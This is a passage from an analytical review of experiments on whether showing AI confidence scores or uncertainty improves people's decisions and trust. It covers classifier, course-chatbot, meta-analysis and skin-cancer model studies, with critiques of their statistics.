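One reason decisions did not improve is that workers seldom disagreed with the model when it was confident, so there were few answers to change. Suppose the model was 15 points more accurate than the workers in the top two confidence bands, and seeing the score made them switch in an extra 20% of disagreements in those bands. If they were no better at choosing which answers to change, their accuracy would rise by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points in those two bands, or 1.2 points across all five.

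The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. It compared 36 workers who saw the score with 36 who did not, and each made 40 decisions. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between the groups is about 1.6 points, and larger if some workers were more skilled than others, so a true gain of one or two points would usually not have reached statistical significance. The finding of no change in accuracy is therefore compatible with a small benefit but not a large one.

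A larger study did find a small benefit. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested 445 people on three sets of records, one from the same census. Participants saw no prediction, a prediction alone, or a prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Predictions greatly improved accuracy, and adding the uncertainty improved it a little more (p = .049). Participants who saw the uncertainty were also better at judging when their own decisions were right.

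However, only 7 of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the predictions they received, compared with 2 of the 150 who saw predictions alone. Marusich and colleagues attribute this to people having the same information as the model. In a second experiment, 600 people saw the uncertainty in one of four formats. Only 34 beat the model, and the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The small benefit in the first experiment is consistent with the display mainly helping people get closer to the model's accuracy.

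The benefit was barely significant, and the uncertainty estimates were unusually good. Marusich and colleagues knew the right answers in advance and checked the estimates against them before showing anyone the estimates. They say their method is meant for experiments, not for real use, where the answers may be unknown.

Papantonis and Belle looked more closely at when a model's help makes people more accurate. They used the same census data and eight attributes as Zhang and colleagues, and selected cases to cover high and low confidence for both the participant and the model. Accuracy improved mainly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident, which is where the model's chance of being right most exceeds the person's. This happened in three of their four conditions, so seeing a prediction may sometimes be enough to improve accuracy.

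None of these studies included people who estimate incomes for a living. A loan officer or tax inspector might know which kinds of managers earn little, and so could do better than the model on some of the cases it is unsure about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this limit but pointed out that their workers were only ten points less accurate than the model. As the example of Persons A and B shows, we can't infer from that average whether experts would do better on the cases where the model is unsure.

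The workers also had little to lose by choosing badly. A correct answer earned them 7 cents more than a wrong one. If the model had a 55% chance of being right and the worker 50%, following the model would have gained the worker 0.05 × 7 cents on average, about a third of a cent. Over the whole session, a worker who was right 75% of the time would have earned only 28 cents more than one who was right 65%.

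### Three classifiers of different accuracy

If the benefit of a confidence score depends on how the user compares with the model, it should change when the model gets better or worse. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, varied both the model's accuracy and the confidence display. They asked 135 crowd workers to identify objects in images distorted with visual noise, choosing from 16 possible answers such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each participant worked with one of three classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories). Classifier A was well below average human accuracy on the task, B was close to it, and C was above it.

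Each participant classified 192 images. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct answer. In one condition, the screen highlighted only the classifier's top choice. In the other, it shaded all 16 options in green, with darker shades for higher confidence. Between 20 and 24 people took part in each combination of classifier and display.

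| Classifier | Odds of changing the first answer, with confidence shown | Odds of a correct final answer, with confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| A (well below human accuracy) | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| B (about human accuracy) | 41% higher | no significant difference |
| C (above human accuracy) | 30% lower | 14% higher |

Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these percentages look larger than the changes in accuracy. On images where 60% of final answers would be right without the confidence display, a 23% cut in the odds lowers accuracy to about 54%, and a 14% increase raises it to about 63%.

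The results for A and B fit the algebra. Always following a classifier changes a person's accuracy by the classifier's accuracy minus their own, even when there are more than two options. Switching more often to a less accurate classifier's answers should therefore lower accuracy, and switching more often to an equally accurate one's should make little difference. But A lowered accuracy only relative to the plain display. Participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in every condition, even with A, so they must have had some skill in choosing which answers to change.

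In the result for C, people followed the more accurate classifier less and still did better, so they must have become more selective about when to follow it. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that participants who were sure of an answer kept it when they saw that the classifier was unsure. Without the confidence display, they may have given up some of these answers because they knew the classifier was usually right. People in this study could apparently combine the classifier's confidence with a useful sense of their own, which a rule based only on the classifier's confidence leaves out.

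The study does not prove that the classifiers' accuracy caused the different results. Classifier A also had the most poorly calibrated confidence, so its scores may have misled people, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of accuracy and calibration. Unlike the plain display, the confidence display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, and a participant might have changed her answer to one of those.

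The small groups are also a problem, as they were with the pilots. The published analysis adjusts for how noisy each image was but describes no adjustment for each participant's skill at the task, and the effects were small enough for differences in skill to matter.

Related experiments support the idea that people can use their own certainty well on this task. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed the classifier's confidence to all participants who received advice. People improved even with a classifier that was less accurate than they were on average. They were most likely to take advice when they were unsure and the classifier was confident. Their policies for when to accept advice were better than 87% to 97% of randomly generated ones, depending on the classifier. Showing the weakest classifier's confidence did not do the same harm as in the 2023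 study, perhaps because this classifier had received some training on noisy images and the weakest one in 2023 had received none.

People's confidence also matched the classifiers' only in part. The correlation was 0.28 for the weakest classifier and 0.47 for the strongest, where 1 would mean that both ranked the images in the same order. In roughly a third of cases with the noisier images, the person's confidence was high and the classifier's was low, or the reverse. In those cases, a person who knows how sure she is can learn something from the classifier's confidence.

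*An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022) suggests three reasons why people did so well. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they are guessing. Having to state their confidence in each answer made them think it over, and the feedback after each image helped them learn when to rely on the classifier. The workers who guessed incomes also received feedback after each case, so feedback alone cannot explain the difference between the studies. Experience may explain more of it, because most people have recognised cats and chairs all their lives, but few have ever guessed a stranger's income from eight facts and found out whether they were right.

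## A university course chatbot: better answers, no more trust

Schmitt and colleagues gave 104 graduate students a chatbot that answered questions about a university course. About half of the students saw a confidence figure, which stayed the same throughout the conversation. This was a much cruder disclosure than in the noisy-image study, where participants saw the classifier's confidence for each image. The students who saw the figure did better on a quiz about the course than those who didn't, but they did not report significantly more trust in the chatbot.

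### The quiz and the transparency statement

The experiment took place before the start of a course with over 160 students. The chatbot, called Hermine, replaced the usual FAQ document, and the researchers made no other course information available at that point.

Each student used Hermine to answer six multiple-choice questions and two open ones. One multiple-choice question asked what happens to a student who misses the first deadline for the feedback assignment, and one open question asked for an overview of everything that counts towards the grade. Students took part voluntarily, and the best performers entered a raffle for vouchers to the university shop.

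Each correct multiple-choice answer earned one point. A grader gave each open answer one to four points for accuracy and completeness, for a maximum total of 14. After the quiz, students rated their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 7 on three statements, including one about being able to depend on it for course information. The study therefore measured trust and task performance, but not reliance.

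The researchers randomly assigned students to four groups. Two groups used a chatbot with its "system confidence" set to 70%, and two used one set to 90%. At each setting, only one group saw a transparency statement.

The statement first appeared in the chatbot's greeting. There, the chatbot told users that its underlying model had been tested on a large dataset of lecture content and possible questions, and gave the confidence percentage. It then added a warning. In the 90% version, this read "although my confidence is high, I may not always give you correct answers". A shorter statement with the percentage followed every long answer about the course, and the chatbot also showed a statement when it could not answer.

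Every version of the greeting described the chatbot as "currently in training", so students in the other two groups also had a hint that it might make mistakes. The experiment therefore compared a detailed warning about mistakes with a vague one.

Students noticed the statement. Those who had seen it agreed more strongly that the chatbot had revealed its confidence and why its recommendations might be flawed (5.61 out of 7, compared with 3.36 for those who hadn't). They were no more likely than other students to agree with a decoy claim that the chatbot had explained its legal guidelines.

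### The four groups compared

| Confidence setting | Statement | Students | Trust (1–7) | Multiple choice (of 6) | Open questions (of 8) | Total (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No | 27 | 4.31 | 5.44 | 5.26 | 10.7 |
| 90% | No | 26 | 3.97 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 10.1 |
| 70% | Yes | 29 | 4.20 | 5.76 | 5.79 | 11.6 |
| 90% | Yes | 22 | 4.36 | 5.95 | 5.45 | 11.4 |

Students without the statement scored 10.4 points on average, and students with it scored 11.5 (p < .01). The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.8 points for the difference, so the true benefit could be small or fairly large.

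Nearly half of the gain came from the multiple-choice questions, where the grader had no room for judgement. Students with the statement made about a quarter as many errors on these six questions as students without it (an average of 0.16, compared with 0.66), although the questions were easy enough that few students in any group made many errors.

Average trust was 4.14 without the statement and 4.27 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .66).

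Schmitt and colleagues had predicted that the statement would raise trust and that students with more trust would perform better. They call the statement's direct effect on performance an unexpected finding. Such a finding needs replication more than a predicted one does, because researchers who examine several relationships are more likely to find one that arose by chance.

Of the 121 students who finished, the researchers removed those who failed an attention check, reported technical difficulties, or had abnormal completion times or answer patterns. They do not report how many they removed from each group. This is also a reason for caution, because if students who struggled with one version were more likely to be removed, the remaining groups would no longer be fully comparable.

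### How much the trust result rules out

The 53 students without the statement and the 51 with it differed by 0.13 points in average trust, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.43. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is therefore roughly

$$0.13 \pm 1.98 \times 1.43\sqrt{\frac{1}{53}+\frac{1}{51}} \approx 0.13 \pm 0.56$$

or from about −0.4 to +0.7 points. The data are compatible with a statement that lowers trust slightly, does nothing, or raises it by half a standard deviation.

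Schmitt and colleagues planned the study to detect large effects. They calculated that they needed at least 18 students per group to detect an effect equivalent to a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, or about 1.1 points of trust, between two equal halves of the sample. If the statement raised trust by 0.4 points, a study of this size would have only about a 30% chance of finding a significant difference. The study therefore provides good evidence against a large increase in trust but little evidence against a small or moderate one.

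The statement may also have had opposite effects at the two confidence settings, which the average would not show. With the statement, trust was 0.39 points higher at 90% confidence and 0.11 points lower at 70%. A designer would hope for roughly this pattern, since a high figure should raise trust and a low one should reduce it, even if average trust stays the same. But the 0.50-point difference between the two effects had a standard error of 0.57, so it may well be noise. The study was too small to test whether students adjusted their trust to the figure.

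### What the percentage referred to

The chatbot's confidence figure referred to how it recognised questions, but a student who reads "My system confidence is 90%" will probably think that nine out of ten answers are right.

Hermine used intent recognition. An intent is what a user wants from a message, such as the date of the exam. The researchers programmed 70 intents and wrote the chatbot's answers in advance. When a student typed a question, the chatbot identified the likely intent using a statistical classifier and a measure of similarity to known questions, then returned the matching answer.

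Confidence in such a match is not necessarily the chance that the answer is right. The *Comparisons* documentation for ChatterBot, one of the software libraries behind Hermine, describes a simple measure that compares texts by their letters. By that measure, "where is the post office?" and "looking for the post office" are 65% similar, but that does not mean there is a 65% chance that one answer suits both. "When is the first deadline?" and "When is the last deadline?" are even more alike in their letters but need different answers. Hermine compared meanings instead of letters, which should avoid some of these mistakes, but any similarity score still has to be checked against correct answers before it can be used as a probability.

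The same warning applies to Rasa, another tool that recognises intents. Its documentation, *Confidence and Fallback Intents*, says the confidence score is "not a true probability that the prediction is correct". One of Rasa's standard configurations usually reports very low scores and another very high ones. The documentation advises developers to compare the scores of correct and incorrect predictions on test questions before choosing a cutoff.

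Schmitt and colleagues seem to have used the 70% and 90% settings as cutoffs of this kind, although they also write about training the system "on" each level. They describe the setting as a barrier to answering, much like the threshold below which a medical system hands a case to a doctor.

If the settings were cutoffs, the displayed percentage would not accurately estimate how often the chatbot is right, even if its scores were well calibrated. A chatbot with a 70% cutoff answers only when its confidence in a match is between 70% and 100%, so with well-calibrated scores, more than 70% of its answers should be right. With poorly calibrated scores, the share of correct answers could be well above or below the displayed figure.

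The setting was also a poor guide to how useful the chatbot was. Students doing the quiz need answers that are correct, but a stricter cutoff may improve accuracy by making the chatbot answer fewer questions. Students at the 90% setting scored slightly lower overall than students at the 70% setting (about 10.7 points against 11.2), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schmitt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control how many answers the chatbot gave or how good they were, and that students might not have noticed any difference between the settings. They do not report how often either version was right.

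### How a fixed figure could improve answers

The percentage stayed the same throughout, like the single reliability figure that McGuirl and Sarter gave half of their pilots. If the statement really improved the students' answers, it must have done so without distinguishing the chatbot's good replies from its bad ones.

Reading that answers may be wrong may have made students more careful. They might have rephrased their questions, reread the replies, or looked through the chatbot's menus for a second answer on the same subject. Hermine had buttons for topics such as dates, group projects and the exam, so students could do this without leaving the chat. Schmitt and colleagues did not measure this behaviour, but they suggest that future studies record how long students spend on the task.

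People can check a chatbot's answers without trusting it less. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 68% said they always verify factual content, and many described checking as a habit. One person usually trusted the chatbot's responses when the question contained all the necessary data, but always checked them anyway. A statement that prompts this habit could improve a student's answers without changing her opinion of the chatbot.

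Interviews with chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) support a related explanation. Some participants used a confidence indicator less to judge whether an answer was true than to decide what to check. Hermine's figure was constant, so students could not use it this way, but it may have encouraged them to check more in general.

Students always saw the percentage and the warning together, so the experiment cannot show which one produced the gain. The gain was about 0.9 points at 70% and 1.3 points at 90%. If students had become more careful because a low number worried them, the gain should have been larger at 70%. The difference between the two gains is too uncertain to settle the matter, but it gives no sign that the particular number was important. A sentence such as "please check important answers" might have worked just as well.

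The statement also mentioned tests on a large dataset. This reassurance could have encouraged some students to keep using the chatbot after a failed question instead of guessing. To separate these possibilities, researchers could give one group only the percentage, another only the warning, a third only the description of the tests, and a fourth no statement. They could then check the chat logs to see whether students rephrased questions or consulted more topics.

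### Errors in the published statistics

The published statistics contain several inconsistencies. The results text describes the third treatment group as having 70% confidence with a statement, but the table and the procedure description list 90%. The text also compares the group with 90% confidence and no statement (10.1 points) with the group that had 70% and a statement (11.6 points), and reports a t-value (the difference divided by its standard error) of 3.01 with p < .1. With 55 students in the two groups, that t-value gives a p-value of about .004, so the reported threshold may be a misprint for .01.

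A more important problem is that the results table lists a significant interaction for the total score (p < .01), but the group averages hardly show one. An interaction here would mean that the statement's effect on performance depended on the confidence setting. The gains of 1.3 and 0.9 points differ by 0.4, only about half the standard error of that difference, which would give a p-value of around .6.

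The table lists an interaction with p < .001 for the multiple-choice score, which is impossible given the averages. The statement raised this score by 0.72 points at 90% and by 0.32 at 70%, again a difference of 0.40. Each student's score was a whole number, so the scores in a group that averaged 5.23 must have varied. Even with the least possible variation, a difference of 0.40 would have a p-value of about .01. The row labelled as an interaction may instead show a comparison among all four groups.

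The claimed interaction on performance is therefore too unreliable to use. The main results are more reliable, because anyone can use the four groups' results to recalculate the averages with and without the statement. The reported tests of the differences between those averages are also consistent with the published standard deviations.

### Why trust might not have risen

To explain why they found no effect on trust, Schmitt and colleagues drew on a short philosophical and psychological paper, *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021). It disputes the common claim that explaining a system makes people trust it, contrasting examples of the claim from the research literature with experiments in which explanations had no effect on trust or reduced it. A later review, *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), also found that many papers assume transparency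 builds trust, while the empirical results are unclear about when it does.

Kästner and colleagues give three reasons why an explanation might fail to raise trust. The person may already trust the system as much as possible, the explanation may reveal a problem, or the person may be unable to understand it or use it to evaluate the system. Schmitt and colleagues apply these reasons to the chatbot's statement and add a fourth, that students had little to lose.

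The trust ratings rule out the first reason for most students. Students who saw no statement rated their trust 4.14 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, which left plenty of room for an increase.

The second reason is possible. The warning could have alerted some students to errors they would not have considered, while the high percentage or the mention of testing could have reassured others. If these reactions cancelled out, trust ratings should vary more among students who saw the statement than among those who did not, but the paper does not report the spread for each group.

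A warning may also have little effect on trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on paragraphs of advice and collected 378 ratings. Participants generally found the advice credible regardless of disclaimer condition, and their trust ratings averaged 3.94 out of 5. They disagreed considerably about how much the disclaimers had influenced them.

The third reason fits the percentage well, because students noticed the statement but may not have known what the figure measured. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* all wanted to know a chatbot's confidence but understood the word in many different ways. Hermine's students had even less chance of interpreting "system confidence" correctly, because it referred to a technical setting and they had no record of past answers to compare it with. The warning was much easier to understand, which could explain why the statement affected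 their work but not their trust.

Low personal risk is a weaker explanation. Students who missed an answer could find it later in the course or ask the professor, and the most they could lose by answering wrongly was a better chance of winning a voucher. Jacovi and colleagues would question whether a questionnaire measures trust when so little is at stake. But students still took the quiz seriously enough to score about 11 out of 14, and the statement still improved their scores.

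A related experiment also suggests that students' trust can change when little is at stake. In *Conversational Agents for Information Retrieval in the Education Domain*, Schmitt, Wambsganss and Leimeister (2022) asked 41 students to use a chatbot for a similar task. Students trusted a chatbot designed around users' needs significantly more than one with a default design. The two designs differed in much more than a single statement, so this does not show that a confidence figure should have had the same effect.

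Students may judge a chatbot mainly by how well the conversation goes. In another education study, Zylowski (2025) reports that participants found an intent-based chatbot significantly less trustworthy than another assistant. Among the important influences on trust were how flexible the conversation was and how well the assistant recognised what users wanted. Someone who has just asked Hermine eight questions has experienced both directly, so a percentage may add little. Schmitt and colleagues also mention students' existing trust in the university, which could extend to an official course chatbot whatever its greeting contains.

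### Trustworthy systems that people do not trust

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that their results call into question the relation between a system's trustworthiness and users' trust. Kästner and colleagues had made a separate argument about this relation. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it meets two conditions:

1. The system works properly in that context.
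2. The person would be justified in believing that it does, if she came to believe it.

To "work properly", a system must do more than meet its technical specification. A hiring system, for example, must also be fair. The second condition makes trustworthiness depend partly on what a person knows. A new cancer detector may be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who doesn't know how it works.

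Neither condition requires anyone to trust the system. An elderly person may know her navigation system is reliable and still be too suspicious of new technology to trust it. Trust also depends on advertising, past experience with similar systems and friends' opinions, none of which a designer controls.

Kästner and colleagues argue that designers should usually put trustworthiness before trust, because it is easier to control and makes harmful mistakes less likely, and because a system that works well can gain trust as people have good experiences with it. A trustworthy system still does no good if people refuse to use it, as with the paper mill controllers that Lee and See described. Kästner and colleagues accept that trust matters too and would ideally have both, but they argue that persuading people to trust a bad system is worse than failing to persuade them to trust a good one.

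By this definition, it is unclear whether Schmitt and colleagues changed Hermine's trustworthiness. Raising the cutoff from 70% to 90% might have made the chatbot more accurate but less helpful, and nobody measured the result. The transparency statement could help to meet the second condition only if it gave students good grounds for believing that the chatbot worked properly. An unexplained percentage that does not measure the accuracy of answers is poor evidence of that.

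The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether making a system more trustworthy raises trust. A better test would compare two chatbots with known and clearly different accuracy, and tell some students how often each had answered similar questions correctly. If even these students trusted the more accurate chatbot no more than the other, that would be evidence that a system can be more trustworthy without being trusted more.

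### Students who trusted the chatbot more also scored higher

In the experiment, each additional point of trust was associated with about 0.34 more points on the quiz, after controlling for the transparency statement (p < .01). Schmitt and colleagues conclude that trust drives performance and advise developers to ensure that users trust their systems, but the data do not justify this advice.

The researchers assigned the transparency statement at random, but they only measured trust, and they did so after the quiz, when students already knew how the chatbot had handled their questions. Suppose one student asks about handing in work late and the chatbot returns the right rule, while another asks whether there is a "penalty" and the chatbot doesn't recognise the question. The first student has a better answer and a good reason to trust the chatbot more. This would produce the same correlation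 between trust and score even if trust had no influence on the score.

Other differences between students could have the same effect. A student who is good at phrasing questions will get more useful replies, and one who feels that the quiz went well may give the chatbot some of the credit. The researchers recorded students' general tendency to trust, familiarity with algorithms and personality, but none of these measures how well the chatbot helped each student.

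Even if trust did improve performance, it could explain little of the statement's benefit. Average trust was only 0.13 points higher among students who saw the statement. At an estimated 0.34 quiz points per point of trust, that difference would account for about 0.04 points of the total 1.1-point gain. The formal test of this indirect path was not significant. Its published estimate of −0.17 appears to be the difference between the indirect effects at the two confidence settings, because it equals the estimated interaction on trust (−0.50) multiplied by 0.34.

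More trust can also make performance worse when a chatbot is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) separated the questions a chatbot had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. Participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, where the estimated effect was −0.37 (p = .028). A positive correlation between trust and quiz scores could therefore mean mainly that Hermine was right more often than wrong on the quiz.

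Researchers could test the effect of trust by changing the chatbot's reputation while keeping its answers the same, as Spain and Bliss did when they described the same aid as either advanced or obsolete. They would also need to include some questions that the chatbot answers wrongly. Otherwise, students who trusted every answer would score highest.

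## Does admitting uncertainty cost a source its trust?

The course chatbot warned students that it might be wrong, and their average trust in it hardly changed. Researchers who study science, news and government statistics have run many more experiments on sources that admit uncertainty. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) pooled 28 of them and found no overall effect on trust in the source. This gives some reassurance that admitting uncertainty doesn't drive people away, but an unchanged average doesn't show that people came to trust the right sources.

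### Twenty-eight experiments

The 28 experiments compared trust between people who were told the uncertainty in the information they received and people who were not. In 23 of them, the difference was not statistically significant. That count is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds, and the abstract gives no pooled effect size or interval. If admitting uncertainty lowered trust by 0.2 standard deviations and each experiment had 50 people per group, each would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a significant difference. About 23 of the 28 would then be expected to show no significant difference.

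Pooling the 28 results is a much better test. Under the same assumptions, their average would have a standard error of about 0.04, so an effect of 0.2 would be easy to detect. The pooled null result is therefore good evidence against a sizeable average loss of trust, provided the experiments were sound.

Many of the experiments had flaws. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), a magazine summary of the review, in 18 of the 28 experiments the message that was supposed to contain no uncertainty had hints of it, such as "about" or "maybe". If both groups read such hints, the difference between them shrinks. In nine experiments the two messages also differed in other ways, such as their complexity.

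Dries and colleagues repeated the analysis with the seven experiments that avoided these problems and again found no effect. But seven experiments of the size imagined above would have a margin of error of about ±0.15 standard deviations, so admitting uncertainty could still slightly raise or lower trust.

### What the sources were

According to Reporterzy.info, seven of the 28 experiments had a scientific source, six a government institution and four a news organisation, while 15 did not specify a source. Some experiments fall into more than one category. All but one of the experiments used fictitious texts. None of these categories is a machine-learning system, so the result applies to such systems only by analogy.

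The analogy is imperfect. Readers may credit a scientist with honesty for risking her reputation by admitting doubt, but a confidence score is the result of a routine calculation, so any credit would have to go to the developer. Most of the experiments also measured trust immediately after a single text, whereas someone using a model may see dozens of scores in an afternoon. In addition, 16 of the experiments expressed uncertainty only in words, while a confidence score is a number.

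Experiments suggest that the effect on trust depends on whether uncertainty is expressed in words or numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020) pooled four experiments on statistics and measured trust in a figure separately from trust in its publisher. People judged figures less reliable when they came with uncertainty (*d* = −0.34, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). The drop was smaller when the uncertainty was given as a numerical range (*d* = −0.15).

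Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested how showing a range around COVID-19 statistics affects trust, in a study of 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source. According to Scimex's press summary of the study, *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, a vague statement that the number could be higher or lower did reduce trust in the source.

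For a designer, it is close to ideal if users trust the number a little less and the source just as much. A doctor who sees "malignant, 55%" should put less weight on that output, but she need not think worse of the system for reporting low confidence. Dries and colleagues' null result concerns only trust in the source, so a designer can't use it to predict whether people will discount the doubtful output.

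### What a zero average can hide

Dries and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ from one experiment to the next. In this model, the result of experiment *i* is

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

where *μ* is the average effect, *u<sub>i</sub>* is how far this experiment's true effect lies from that average, and *e<sub>i</sub>* is sampling error. A pooled null means that *μ* is close to zero. If every *u<sub>i</sub>* is also zero, admitting uncertainty makes no difference anywhere. But if the *u<sub>i</sub>* have a standard deviation of 0.2, about one experiment in six has a true loss of trust larger than 0.2, and another one in six has a gain that large.

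The effect of admitting uncertainty can depend on the kind of uncertainty. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (*d* = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (*d* = −0.12). Pooling the two kinds would give an average effect near zero.

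Dries and colleagues looked for such differences in an exploratory comparison of subgroups and found none. But with only 28 experiments, each subgroup was small, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

Admitting uncertainty can also have opposite effects on people within one experiment, which comparing results between experiments would not reveal. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed that this happens because someone who already agrees with the evidence may dislike hearing that it is uncertain, while someone who disagrees may find the same admission reassuring. According to Reporterzy.info, this fit with prior beliefs was the only factor that changed people's reactions in the reviewed experiments. Political sympathies, education and intelligence did not.

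*What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* cites earlier work by Johnson and Slovic to point out that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but less competent. A single reader may have both reactions, so a questionnaire that averages honesty and competence into one trust score could show no change.

### Peer grades in an online course

*How Much Information* (Kizilcec, 2016) found similarly opposite reactions to an algorithm. The idea for the study came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students upset by this calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical correction, but became upset again when he showed them the original and corrected grades.

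Kizilcec tested the same sequence in a large online course where students graded each other's essays. An algorithm adjusted each essay's grade for how harsh and how accurate its graders tended to be. The analysis covered 103 students, randomly assigned to three levels of transparency. The low group saw only the adjusted grade and a sentence attributing it to their peers. The medium group also read that the system had adjusted the grade for the graders' "bias and accuracy", with a brief account of the statistical method. The high group saw all this, plus each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had changed it.

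On the same page, students answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. Every student had also graded their own essay, and Kizilcec counted a student's expectations as violated if they had graded themselves more than two points above the grade they received.

| Transparency | Students | Average trust, grade lower than expected | Average trust, grade about as expected |
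|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 34 | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 30 | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Transparency had no significant effect on trust overall (p = .42), but its effect depended on whether the grade met the student's expectations (p = .035). In the low- and high-transparency groups, disappointed students rated their trust in the system more than a point lower than satisfied students did. In the medium-transparency group, disappointed and satisfied students trusted it equally.

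The explanation seems to have closed the gap in trust between disappointed and satisfied students. Compared with the low group, trust in the medium group was 0.70 points higher among disappointed students and 0.48 points lower among satisfied ones. Overall average trust rose by less than 0.2 points, so the average alone would suggest that the explanation had almost no effect.

Kizilcec instead interprets the pattern as showing that the explanation restored disappointed students' trust and left satisfied students unaffected, since people whose expectations are met have little reason to read closely. The data cannot show which interpretation is right. If about half of the medium group were disappointed, as in the other two groups, the standard error is about 0.4 for the 0.70-point rise among disappointed students and about 0.3 for the 0.48-point fall among satisfied ones. The evidence for the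 fall is nearly as strong as the evidence for the rise, and neither is statistically significant on its own.

The clearest change among disappointed students is the 0.95-point difference between the medium and high groups. Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades either confused these students or drew their attention back to a result they thought unfair. The high group did report understanding the system less well than the medium group.

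The study has weaknesses besides its small groups. One of the four trust questions asked how well students understood the grading, so an explanation could raise the trust score just by informing them. Another asked about trust in their peers rather than the algorithm. Kizilcec also could not assign disappointment at random, and students who overrate their own essays may react to explanations differently from other students.

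None of the messages stated how likely the grade was to be wrong. The raw grades came closest, because they showed a student how far the graders disagreed. The medium explanation was more of a reassurance, since it described a correction that made grades fairer. It would therefore be risky to infer that a confidence score raises trust among users who dislike a model's output.

### Should a warning lower trust?

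One reading of the evidence is that a system can disclose its uncertainty without losing users' trust. The pooled experiments give little support to any worry developers may have that users will abandon a system that admits its limits. If disclosure does not lower trust on average, developers can base their decision on the other reasons for it, such as people's interest in knowing what they are relying on.

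Disclosing uncertainty may also protect trust later. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes a study by Batteux and colleagues of announcements about COVID-19 vaccines. Admitting uncertainty about how well a vaccine worked did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When later evidence showed that the vaccine worked less well than announced, trust in the government representative generally fell, but less among people who had heard about the uncertainty from the start.

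On the other reading, average trust is the wrong measure. Lee and See advised designing for appropriate trust, and trust in an unreliable system should fall after an honest warning. If it stays the same, users may not have taken in the warning.

A small example shows why an average cannot decide between the two readings. An office uses two translation programs, one right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the staff trust both as if they were right 70% of the time. An honest accuracy figure should raise their trust in the first program by 20 points and lower it in the second by 20. The average change is zero, exactly as it would be if the staff had ignored the figures. In general, if *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reliability of system *i* and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the reliability users credit it with, the ideal average change across *n* systems is

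$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - t_i) = \bar r - \bar t$$

Average trust should therefore rise after disclosure only if users had underrated the systems overall, and fall if they had overrated them. Since researchers can't tell from an average whether disclosure worked, they need a test like the one Jacovi and colleagues suggested, which measures whether trust rises and falls with the system's quality.

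*Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022) tested labels that rated the quality of the evidence behind public-health information. People trusted the information less, and used it less in their decisions, when the label described the evidence as low in quality or uncertain. A high-quality label made no significant difference compared with no label, perhaps because people assume that published evidence is good unless told otherwise. Labels like these would therefore lower average trust, but that would be a sign that they worked, because the drop would come from people trusting weak evidence less.

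The second reading is the better guide for confidence scores, which are meant to make users treat some outputs differently from others. The first is still useful to developers, who have little reason to withhold uncertainty for fear of losing users' goodwill. Both readings can be right about the same display if people keep trusting the system while discounting its doubtful outputs, but a single trust score could not separate trust in the system from trust in a particular output.

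### Telling lay users about a skin-cancer model's weaknesses

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether showing people a model's limitations helps them match their trust to its performance. They recruited 418 people in the United Kingdom, most without medical expertise. Each person judged a model's output on photographs of 15 skin lesions, which the model checked for melanoma. A fixed panel displayed the model's melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the training data, and a map of the pixels that most influenced the output.

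The experimenters randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions to the model. One group saw no examples of the model's output. Three groups saw two examples each: two confident ones, two unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth, the limitation group, saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the output, even though the lesion was the same. All five groups learned the model's overall accuracy.

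After each lesion, participants used a slider to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and they estimated its accuracy. The 10% of participants with the most accurate estimates earned a £1.50 bonus, which gave everyone a reason to judge carefully without encouraging them to report high or low trust.

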